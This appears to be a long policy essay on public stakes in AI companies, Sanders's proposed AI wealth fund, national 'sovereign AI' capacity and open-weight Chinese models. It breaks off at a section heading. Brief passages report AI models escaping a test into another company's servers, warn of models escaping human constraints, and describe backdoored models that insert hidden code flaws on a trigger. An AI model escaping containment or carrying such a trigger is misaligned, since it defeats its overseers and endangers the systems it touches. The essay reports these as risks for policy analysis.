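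A warrant is the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose the government guarantees a loan for a data centre and receives warrants for 1 percent of a company worth $852 billion. If the company doubles in value, the government can buy shares worth about $17 billion for $8.5 billion. If the company's value falls, the government lets the warrants lapse. In 1983 the US Treasury raised $311 million by selling the warrants it had received for rescuing the carmaker Chrysler. Warrants are easier to defend than a levy because they compensate taxpayers for a risk they are already taking, but they only work if the companies need public help.

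A broad index fund would own a small part of every large company. This is closest to what OpenAI's paper describes, and its breadth is an important advantage because nobody knows which companies will profit most from superintelligence. Competition could force AI developers to sell their models cheaply, in which case the gains would go to the drug companies and banks that use the models, or to the chipmakers that supply the developers.

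### How Sanders's bill would work

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, paid in stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. A company with 100 million shares could pay by issuing another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

The $200 million threshold is low for an industry with trillion-dollar companies. If a company's AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose half their stake. A growing start-up would have a strong reason to turn customers away, and investors would pay less for any start-up that might cross the threshold. A tax that rose gradually with a company's size would avoid these problems. The bill's penalty for not paying is also strangely small. Leddy reports that a company would owe $1 million on top of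 the tax, about an hour's sales for a company that takes in $9 billion a year.

Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. AT&T, by comparison, took about two years to split up after agreeing to in 1982. The new AI company could not own a non-AI business, lend to one or share directors with one. Google would have to separate its AI from a search engine that now relies on it, and its AI researchers would lose the advertising profits that pay for their chips. xAI would have to leave SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns it.

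The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Since the fund would own a half share of the covered businesses, this implies that they are worth $14 trillion in total, over five times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the fund's value would therefore come from other businesses, probably including chip, cloud computing and data centre companies, since the tax also covers AI infrastructure.

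Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5 percent of its average value each year, or about $1,000 for every American. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, Sanders told reporters (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A fund worth $7 trillion would need $350 billion a year. Because it would own half the companies' shares, they would have to pay $700 billion to all their shareholders. That is more than all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, together paid in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, and if they paid no dividends, the fund could have nothing to distribute.

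His office also says that if AI companies lost value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government." The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but half the loss would fall on the fund and would hurt anyone who had come to rely on its payments.

### What would each American get?

The table uses Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price has moved a lot since then. The last row assumes that all listed American companies are worth $70 trillion in total. The payments assume that a fund distributes 4 percent of its value to 340 million people each year, a rate that a diversified fund can usually sustain over the long run.

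| Public stake | Total value | Value per American | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 percent of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| Half of both companies | $1.3 trillion | $3,826 | $153 |
| Sanders's estimated fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |
| 5 percent of all listed American companies | $3.5 trillion | $10,294 | $412 |

At today's values, a 5 percent stake in each of the two leading AI developers would pay a family of four about $60 a year. A 5 percent stake in the whole stock market would pay more than twice as much as a 50 percent stake in both developers, and would not require defining what counts as an AI company.

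American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If AI eliminated a tenth of that, the fund would need to distribute $1.3 trillion a year to replace those wages, or about $3,800 for every American. If it paid out 4 percent of its value each year, the fund would need to be worth $32.5 trillion. If the public owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would need to be worth a combined $65 trillion, which is 25 times their current value and nearly as much as the whole American stock market today. If the public owned 5 percent, they would need to be worth $650 trillion.

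Growth on that scale is hard to imagine in an ordinary economy, but superintelligence could make it more plausible. However, share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI, so a fund that bought at today's prices would earn unusually high returns only if AI proved even more profitable.

### Alaska and Norway

Supporters of a public fund often cite Alaska and Norway, which both invest money from oil. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that now owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares.

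| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate value | More than $80 billion | About $2 trillion |
| Value per resident | More than $100,000 | More than $350,000 |
| Usual annual withdrawal | 5 percent of average value | About 3 percent |
| What residents receive | A yearly payment, $1,000 in 2025, and state services | Public services, through the national budget |
| Investments | American and foreign | Foreign only |

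These funds are large per person because few people share the income from a lot of oil. A gift of 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth about a thousandth as much per American as Alaska's fund is per resident. Both funds have had decades to grow, and they spread their money over thousands of investments, so neither would collapse if one industry did. Sanders's plan copies Alaska's 5 percent withdrawal but would put all the fund's money into AI and forbid it to sell its holdings.

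DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway were investing income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take property from private owners. Sanders replies that people created the foundation of AI together, through the writing and creative work on which companies trained their models. That is a good argument for payment, but it isn't clear that the American public should receive it. Much of the work belongs to particular authors, who could claim royalties, and many of them live in other countries. Sanders has a stronger case when public money, land or research has helped a company directly.

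Alaska also shows that a yearly cheque gives people a strong reason to defend a fund, and makes it hard for a government to stop paying when it needs the money elsewhere. In 2016 its governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit. Two years later voters chose a successor who had promised to restore it in full.

### The case for ownership

Most people live mainly on wages. Noema reports that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares, so if AI moved income from workers to shareholders, most households would lose more than they gained. A public stake would be a kind of insurance. The shares should be worth the most if AI replaces a large part of the workforce, which is when people would need the income. They will be worth little if AI falls short of expectations, but people will still have their jobs.

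This argument also supports acquiring a stake early. If a government waits until unemployment has risen, share prices will already reflect the profits from automation, and the owners will have more money to resist a levy. A stake that looks trivial in 2026 might be valuable in 2036, and the public would benefit from it without having to win a new vote on taxes.

Owning shares would also give the public part of the gains that ordinary taxes don't reach for years. A company that spends everything it earns on data centres has no taxable profit, even if its value rises tenfold. Its shareholders don't pay capital gains tax until they sell, and they can borrow against their shares in the meantime. A public fund's shares would rise in value along with the company.

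Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, add that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Sanders similarly argues for public control, through a body that could stop a company from doing something harmful rather than only tax it afterwards. This could appeal to people who want to slow AI development, because an owner with enough votes in every leading American developer could make all the laboratories wait for safety tests.

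### Who would vote the shares?

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also have "equal representation on each company's board", according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). With exactly half the votes, it could block a decision, but to pass one it would need the support of at least one other shareholder or director.

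A 5 percent stake would provide far less control. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, so the government could own ordinary shares without a say in who runs the company. It could also hold non-voting shares, or promise to vote with the directors, as it did on most matters at Intel. These arrangements would protect the company from political interference, but the public would get only money, and very little of it from a stake this small.

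Free-market critics at the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute expect public ownership to lead to cartels and political control. The cartel risk comes from owning competitors. If OpenAI cuts its prices and wins a customer from Anthropic, a fund that owns half of each company gains nothing from the switch and loses money because the customer pays less. The fund would earn more if the two companies stopped competing. A government that owned the established companies would also have a reason to write rules that kept newcomers out.

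The danger of political control is just as serious. A chatbot that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people could influence an election, and the commission's members would owe their jobs to politicians. A president might press them to change how a model discusses his record, or to direct contracts to his supporters. Choosing nominees from a bipartisan list would help, but one president would nominate all seven members unless the bill staggered their terms across several administrations.

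Supporters can answer that the alternative is control by a few unelected executives. They can also propose limiting the commission's votes to a short list of decisions, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test, and requiring it to publish every vote. But advocates of slowing down like the commission's power to make all the laboratories wait, while free-market critics worry that the same power limits competition. A short list of decisions cannot remove that conflict, although it can make abuse easier to spot.

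### Would the owner still regulate?

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, writes that the reported talks raise questions about regulatory conflicts. DeHaven doubts that the government could stay neutral while owning part of the companies, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can sue, prosecute or subsidise them.

Suppose government testers find that a new model can help people design biological weapons, and delaying its release would cut AI share prices by 10 percent. If the public owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would lose about $4 billion, or roughly $13 per person, which is too little for anyone to risk an attack over. If it owned Sanders's $7 trillion fund, it would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Officials would face pressure from voters as well as from the companies.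 So while a small stake creates little conflict but pays almost nothing, one large enough to replace wages would give the whole country a financial reason to oppose strict safety rules.

This is a strong objection for anyone who wants to slow AI down. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to "slow it down", but the cheques would be largest if the commission let the companies grow as fast as they could. The government already gains from AI companies' profits through tax, so it has some conflict of interest even without shares. But tax revenue is less visible to voters than a cheque, and it doesn't fall the day after a regulator makes an announcement, as a share price can.

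Norway largely avoids the problem by investing only abroad, where other governments regulate the companies. The United States cannot do this, because most of the leading AI companies are American. It could put the fund and the safety regulator under separate bodies with separate budgets, and have independent laboratories publish test results so that officials could not quietly ignore them. A broad index fund would help more, because if strict rules on AI developers protected banks and hospitals from cyberattacks, the fund's losses on some shares would come with gains on others.

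### Could a stake become a bailout?

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with so much money at stake would make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

Lenders may not believe a written promise that the government won't rescue an AI company. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated on their bonds that the government did not guarantee the debt. Investors assumed that the government would rescue the companies anyway, and lent to them at low interest rates for years. The government eventually put about $190 billion into them. AI developers that could borrow on similar terms would build more data centres than their own prospects justified, and would have an unfair advantage over competitors without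 a public shareholder.

For this reason, a gift of shares may be less generous than it looks. If the government's involvement raised OpenAI's valuation from $852 billion to $897 billion, the other shareholders' 95 percent would be worth as much as the whole company had been. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI in talks to hand Trump's White House a $43bn stake* (Young, 2026). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Nobody outside the talks knows whether OpenAI expected anything in return. A government could reduce the suspicion by publishing the terms and accepting shares from every company on the same conditions, with no promises about contracts or rules.

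### Could taxes do the same work?

The corporate tax already gives the government a share of company profits. A company that pays the full federal rate owes 21 cents of each dollar of profit and keeps 79. A public owner with 5 percent of the shares has a claim on about 4 of those 79 cents. Congress could collect the same amount by raising the rate from 21 to 25 percent, without choosing which companies count as AI companies, appointing anyone to a board or becoming a part-owner of businesses it regulates. Matching the half stake in Sanders's proposal would require a rate of about 60 percent.

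Amodei mostly favours taxes, though he also mentions "universal capital accounts", which would give people investments of their own. With individual accounts, citizens would own the shares directly, so politicians would have less chance to control the companies or spend the money on something else. But unless the law prevented it, some people would sell early and have nothing left when they needed the money.

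Taxes work less well than shares if AI companies stay unprofitable for years while their value keeps rising, or if they move their profits abroad. Shares capture those gains better, but a fund needs dividends or sales to turn them into income. Congress could combine the two by taxing profits now and putting part of the revenue into an index fund that invests across the whole economy. At $100 billion a year and a 5 percent return after inflation, the fund would be worth about $1.3 trillion after ten years, about what half of OpenAI and Anthropic combined is worth today. If the shortest forecasts for superintelligence are right, the fund would hold little when the first large job losses came, and the government would have to support people from taxes anyway.

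## What can other countries build?

No country besides the United States and China is close to training a frontier model on its own. The United Kingdom's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Most governments could afford the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to run and test good models at home. They would still have to get new models from American or Chinese companies and chips from foreign factories.

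### China's plans for AI

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses mostly on getting people and firms to use the technology. The target is more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

The central government sets the goals and pays for some of the most expensive parts. In 2024 it and state banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of a national chip fund. The central government has chosen eight regions for large data centre clusters, several of them in the west, where land and power are cheap. Provinces and cities compete for AI companies by offering land, electricity and subsidies. Shenzhen, for example, promised vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year towards training models.

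Local competition gets data centres built quickly, but not always where they are needed. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported estimates from the Chinese press that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Officials had built data centres ahead of demand, often far from customers or without the chips that developers wanted. Subsidies for buildings could not make up for the shortage of advanced chips, which is still China's main constraint.

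Chinese companies have done well despite that shortage. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The best Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said at a July press conference that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up Legislation on AI*. The agency also planned more basic research and national sites where firms can test AI applications before using them widely.

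### How Chinese officials write about superintelligence

None of these targets depends on superintelligence, but Chinese state publications do discuss it. The strongest language so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan does not use the word superintelligence, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is a common account of how superintelligence would arise.

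The warning is one sentence in a long essay, most of which is about the weaknesses of international AI governance, such as slow negotiations and poorly enforced rules, and how countries could fix them. Qing Yuan wants governments to keep AI under human control and to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also attacks unilateral export controls, and does not ask anyone to slow down.

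The NDRC took a similar position at a briefing on 3 November. Sina Finance (2026) reports that NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide in 2026 and that no single company or country could solve the problem. He called for countries to develop safety standards together and warn each other of software flaws. The agency also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, and faster work on a general AI law. China still has no such law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

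jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. That caution seems right, because the same website had said in July that loss of control was a real risk but that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Zhong (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, wrote this after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

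Chinese company leaders are more direct about where the technology might go. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe more in human-level AI than in superintelligence. If so, American officials who cite a Chinese race to superintelligence to justify their own speed may be describing a race that China's government has not announced. But China could change course quickly, because its companies would need many of the same chips and researchers for either goal.

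The texts give negotiators a starting point. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting gives little detail. Given what Qing Yuan writes about export controls, any wider agreement would probably have to cover chips as well as safety.

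### What happened in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government gave other countries a reason to want their own AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers abroad got Fable back on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions and some trusted partners.

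In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey base their case for national AI capacity on this episode. They note that the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration cancelled that rule before its main obligations took effect. The June order went further by restricting the use of a model running on a company's own computers. The US government published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies.

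The paper's greatest concern is computer security. Hackers can get access to strong models by downloading open weights or misusing ordinary accounts, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. A country that loses access to the best American models could therefore face attackers who have strong AI while its own defenders do not.

Some writers compare AI to satellite navigation. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems, partly because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. The comparison explains why allies do not fully trust American assurances. But AI is harder for a country to build for itself, because a navigation satellite works for many years and a frontier model is out of date within a year.

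Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country should plan for another cut-off like the one in June, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They are probably right, although June may have been an exception. Most customers had the models back within three weeks, and foreign sales give American companies a strong reason to resist another cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses, such as unpatched software, so a poor country would get more protection from fixing those than from buying AI chips.

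### What a country gets at each layer

"Sovereign AI" can mean anything from a chip factory to a chatbot that speaks the national language. The table combines Woodward and Rogoyski's rough costs with an estimate for chipmaking.

| Layer | What the country gains | Rough cost | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Services keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, and a model that someone else trained |
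| Testing models | Its own judgement of what a model can do | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to closed models, which developers can refuse |
| Adapting an open model | Better results in its languages and industries | Under $10 million per model | Newer models to adapt |
| Training a frontier model | Control over how the model behaves and who may use it | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the computers | Chips and scarce researchers |
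| Making advanced chips | A supply of hardware | Tens of billions of dollars | Dutch chipmaking machines, materials and design software |

The cost jumps at frontier training and keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI figures showing that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion.

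Matching an older model is much cheaper than building a frontier one. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. After two years, matching a model that needed $1 billion of compute would take about $125 million, even without cheaper chips. A middle-sized country can therefore afford to train something like the frontier model of two years earlier. It would usually do better to download an open model that is only months behind the frontier, unless it has a reason to distrust every open model available.

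Running models on domestic machines is the best value for most countries. A tax office or hospital can keep working during a dispute with the United States, and sensitive records can stay on those machines. The country also keeps legal control over how officials use the system. The chips it already has will keep running if deliveries stop, although it does not control the supply of new ones.

### The United Kingdom

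Britain has excellent researchers but no independent frontier AI company. Google DeepMind began in London, but an American company owns it. In January 2025 the government published a plan to expand public computing capacity, and it has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold increase by 2030.

Capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year of the plan. Nearly all of it comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The exaFLOPS figures measure fast, low-precision arithmetic, so the number of chips is a better guide. If a frontier training run takes 240 million chip-hours, as assumed earlier, Isambard-AI would need about five years to complete one. A private site that the Dutch company Nebius is building in Finland has room for 60,000 chips, eleven times as many, according to *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026).

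Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison of 5 megawatts with a cluster 25 to 35 times larger relies on a blog post and a consultancy's estimates, but chip counts suggest a gap of similar size. The government's 2025 roadmap gives a 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPS, which equals roughly 110,000 chips of the kind used in Isambard-AI, or about one frontier training cluster in 2026. The leading companies will have larger clusters by 2030.

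The target makes more sense as a plan for research and public services. Isambard-AI is large enough for universities to train small models and run thousands of experiments. A group of British companies is using it to train an open national model, due in late 2026. The government also plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030.

The Sovereign AI Unit, which the British government set up in 2025, began a £500 million investment phase in April 2026 to back British companies. The following month, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, about a hundred times as much. The unit cannot pay for a British rival to Anthropic, but it could help companies that make specialised chips or security tools, in fields where a few tens of millions of pounds still matter.

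The AI Security Institute may be Britain's best investment. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Few governments could have judged for themselves whether the model was dangerous. Testing also gives British officials some influence with American companies, which get useful findings in return for access. But it doesn't give them the power to stop a release or keep a model available, and the June cut-off affected British users along with everyone else.

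Private investment could add far more computing capacity than the public programme, but Britain has trouble attracting it. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England that would have had between 8,000 and 31,000 chips. Even the smallest version would have had more chips than Isambard-AI. Zhou puts British industrial electricity at about four times the American price and the wait for a grid connection at three to eight years. Faster grid connections might therefore add more computing capacity in Britain than another supercomputer would, although OpenAI would decide who used its site.

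### Europe, India and the Gulf

| | Money committed | Capacity delivered | Main outside dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for very large AI sites, within a €200 billion investment target | No site of that size yet; the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 chips | Imported chips |
| India | About $1.14 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips available through private providers by late 2025 | Imported chips, foreign capital |
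| United Arab Emirates | A reported $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon open-weight models; the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus was due in 2026 | American chips and export conditions |

The European Union wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would hold at most 500,000, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in xAI's Colossus 2 data centre. European companies and universities could still make good use of the gigafactories, because they rent much of their computing power from American firms. But industrial electricity in Europe costs about twice as much as in the United States, which raises the price of computing. The headline figure of €200 billion is a target for combined public and private investment, not an EU budget.

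India has been more economical. The government subsidises time on chips that private cloud companies own, so it got a large pool of capacity without building every data centre itself. It also supports models for Indian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to serve well. Singh and Sengupta (2025), who work at the consulting firm Accenture, warn in *Sovereign AI* that India may still end up with "sovereign inputs" without control over the results. They point out that a model needs updates, monitoring and corrections for years after training, and that India has no coordinated way to provide them.

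Singh and Sengupta use a simple model to show why a balanced programme works better. They score a country's data and computing capacity each from 0 to 1, and part of its control over AI models depends on the two scores multiplied together. A country with 0.9 for data and 0.1 for computing gets 0.09, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.25. A country therefore gains little from excellent records in its own languages until it has chips, or from chips until it has data.

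In the same model, each extra foreign partnership brings less new knowledge than the last but adds the same exposure to foreign pressure, so a government should stop adding partners when the benefit of another one only equals the added risk. This is a sensible way to think about the choice, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to make it. The events of June 2026 also suggest that the risk is not constant, since a country can in one day lose everything it gets from a supplier.

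The United Arab Emirates has the money to go much further. It has trained its own Falcon models and reached an agreement with Washington on a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, which would use a thousand times as much electricity as Isambard-AI. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. The campus will allow the Emirates to host frontier computing, and the rent and jobs could be valuable. It also makes the country more important to American companies, but the country still depends on them because the United States could stop the supply of new chips.

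About 70 percent of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index's conclusion that a national data centre often just replaces dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on American hardware.

### Who profits from sovereignty?

The companies that governments depend on also market their products as a way to gain independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) studies Nvidia's corporate blog and material from the large cloud companies and model developers. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang tells governments that "every country needs sovereign AI", which in practice usually means buying Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign clouds" that keep European customers' data in Europe, but the US CLOUD Act still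 allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

Yew and colleagues compare these offers with twentieth-century oil concessions. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. British managers in Iran used complicated royalty formulas to turn arguments about control of the oil into arguments about accounting. When oil-producing countries later took ownership, many still needed foreign engineers, because local workers had learned to operate the suppliers' machines but not to design their own.

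The authors see a similar risk in Nvidia's training programmes, which have reached more than 100,000 developers in India. Nvidia gives away much of its software for building models, but commercial use requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for one European gigafactory would cost $450 million a year, though a customer of that size would presumably negotiate. The developers could learn other tools, but every application they have built on Nvidia's software makes switching more expensive.

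Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with oil has limits. Oil companies extracted a resource from the country, while AI companies are selling one to it. The comparison also fits some products better than others. A government that buys chips owns them and can run any compatible model on them, but one that rents a sovereign cloud can lose it if the provider ends the service. The French digital minister's term "sovereignty-washing" is fair for the cloud contract if the American owner still controls how the cloud operates, but less fair for a data centre that a country's own staff can run without the supplier's help.

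A useful test, from Tran (2026) in *Who Can Change Course?*, is whether an institution could actually switch to another supplier. A ministry that wanted to leave its cloud provider might have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace its security systems and retrain staff. If that would take three years, owning the data centre building makes little difference. A government could require every supplier to show, before signing a contract, that the service can move to another provider within a few months.

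### Sharing capacity with allies

Ten countries could jointly buy a 100,000-chip cluster for $300 million to $500 million each, which many middle-sized economies could afford. The European Union already pools money for supercomputers, and the United Arab Emirates has paid for one in India that uses American chips. Countries that share a cluster could also combine their researchers, who are harder to find than money.

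Countries that share a computing facility would have to agree on who gets to use it when demand exceeds capacity. Ordinary research can wait, but ten governments facing the same cyberattack would all need computing time on the same day. The host country would also have physical control of the facility. A treaty could guarantee each member a minimum share of computing time and require copies of important models to be kept in several countries, so that no host could cut off the others completely.

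Sharing with the United States gives other countries access to better technology but doesn't solve the June problem. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allies to negotiate published rules for any future restriction, advance notice, and exceptions for those who defend hospitals and power grids. Such promises cost almost nothing compared with a computing cluster. A president could break them, as Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with GPS suggests, but breaking a promise to thirty countries would do more diplomatic damage than sending one company an unexplained letter.

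### Specialising in a bottleneck

A country can also make itself hard to cut off by supplying something AI companies cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures those chips, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory they need. These countries have more influence over AI than their own AI models alone would give them.

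Few other countries can soon copy Taiwan or the Netherlands. Taiwan needed decades to get where it is, and a government that started today would have to guess what the industry will lack in the 2040s. Having such a company also gives a country less leverage than it seems to. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government has restricted sales to China under pressure from Washington. Countries that already have such a company should use it in negotiations, but for the rest, building one is a long-term plan.

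### Using open-weight models

Most countries already have the cheaper option of downloading a model and keeping it. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Zhou reports that Kimi K3 came fourth in an independent ranking of 189 models, and that leading Chinese models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American ones.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At $2.50 per chip-hour, one installation costs about $1.4 million a year, and a national health service would need many. Downloaded weights therefore give a country little protection without domestic data centres to run them.

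Open models are also weaker at some important tasks. The British and American testers tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the full 32-step attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help.

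Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the US government was also considering limits on access to Chinese models. In response, the Little Tech Association, writing to officials for 179 founders and companies, accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in a hostile country controls the model or operates it remotely. It opposed such rules for firms that run downloaded weights domestically, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or can access their data.

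The security risk of using a Chinese model depends on how a company runs it. The Chinese authorities may be able to read questions sent to a server in China, but not those processed by downloaded weights on the company's own isolated machines. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular signal, and then write software with a hidden flaw. Testers have no reliable way to rule this out. That is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of power stations and defence systems, but a weak reason to stop a shop from using them to sort its customers' emails.

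American companies have commercial interests in this dispute. In the same week as the association's letter, OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington, while Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and competition from free models reduces what they can charge. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed.

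A country outside both blocs has to choose between an American service that Washington can withdraw and a Chinese model that might contain something harmful. It can reduce both risks by using American and Chinese suppliers for different work, and by keeping a non-Chinese open model in reserve. France's Mistral makes such models, and Meta released one in August 2026. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing new weights, in which case existing copies would still work but slowly fall behind.

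Nobody can recall published model weights, which helps a country that wants protection from American export controls but hurts one that wants a worldwide halt to dangerous models. One compromise would be to publish models freely up to a certain level of ability and share stronger ones only with governments that accept inspections, though China and the United States would have to agree on that level.

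The value of open models as a fallback also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If closed models improve twice as fast as before and open ones stay eight months behind, the gap will equal about sixteen months of progress at the old pace. That would hardly matter to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to people defending a power grid against an attacker with the newest model. No national programme outside the United States and China is large enough to close that gap.

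## Are these proposals policy plans or attempts to set the agenda?

OpenAI's April 2026 paper is openly an attempt to set the agenda. OpenAI published it to "kick-start" a conversation and described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Critics charge that the paper steers officials towards options that suit OpenAI while the company's lobbyists fight the options that don't. OpenAI's lobbying in 2024 and 2025 strongly supports this charge, but it is weaker from June 2026, when the company began asking for compulsory testing.

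### Power over what gets discussed

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group has power if it can stop a question from coming up, so that officials debate only what is harmless to the group. Political scientists used to measure power by looking at who won when a government made a decision, which overlooks this kind of power. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a professor who plans to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, partly because he fears his colleagues will think him disloyal. A researcher who studied only the meeting's decisions would find no sign that anyone had used power.

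The power to keep an option out of a debate is hard to prove. An option may be missing because someone kept it out or because few people wanted it, so a researcher has to find people who wanted it and learn what stopped them.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how a subject gets onto the agenda. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that officials notice problems, specialists work on solutions and the political mood shifts, largely independently of one another. A big change becomes possible when the three come together, often only briefly, in what he called a policy window. People with a favourite solution prepare it in advance and, when a window opens, attach it to whatever problem officials are worried about.

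OpenAI's plans for the November midterms fit this description closely. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that Chris Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged", to release after the vote. Lehane called election day an "electoral portal from one era to the next." The plans included mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems and a campaign to rename data centres "AI compute campuses". OpenAI also hoped to influence people who might run for president in 2028. Trade unions and charities time their proposals in the same way, and this is not improper, but it makes the date of an OpenAI proposal poor evidence of when a problem became urgent.

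### Three critical readings and a hopeful one

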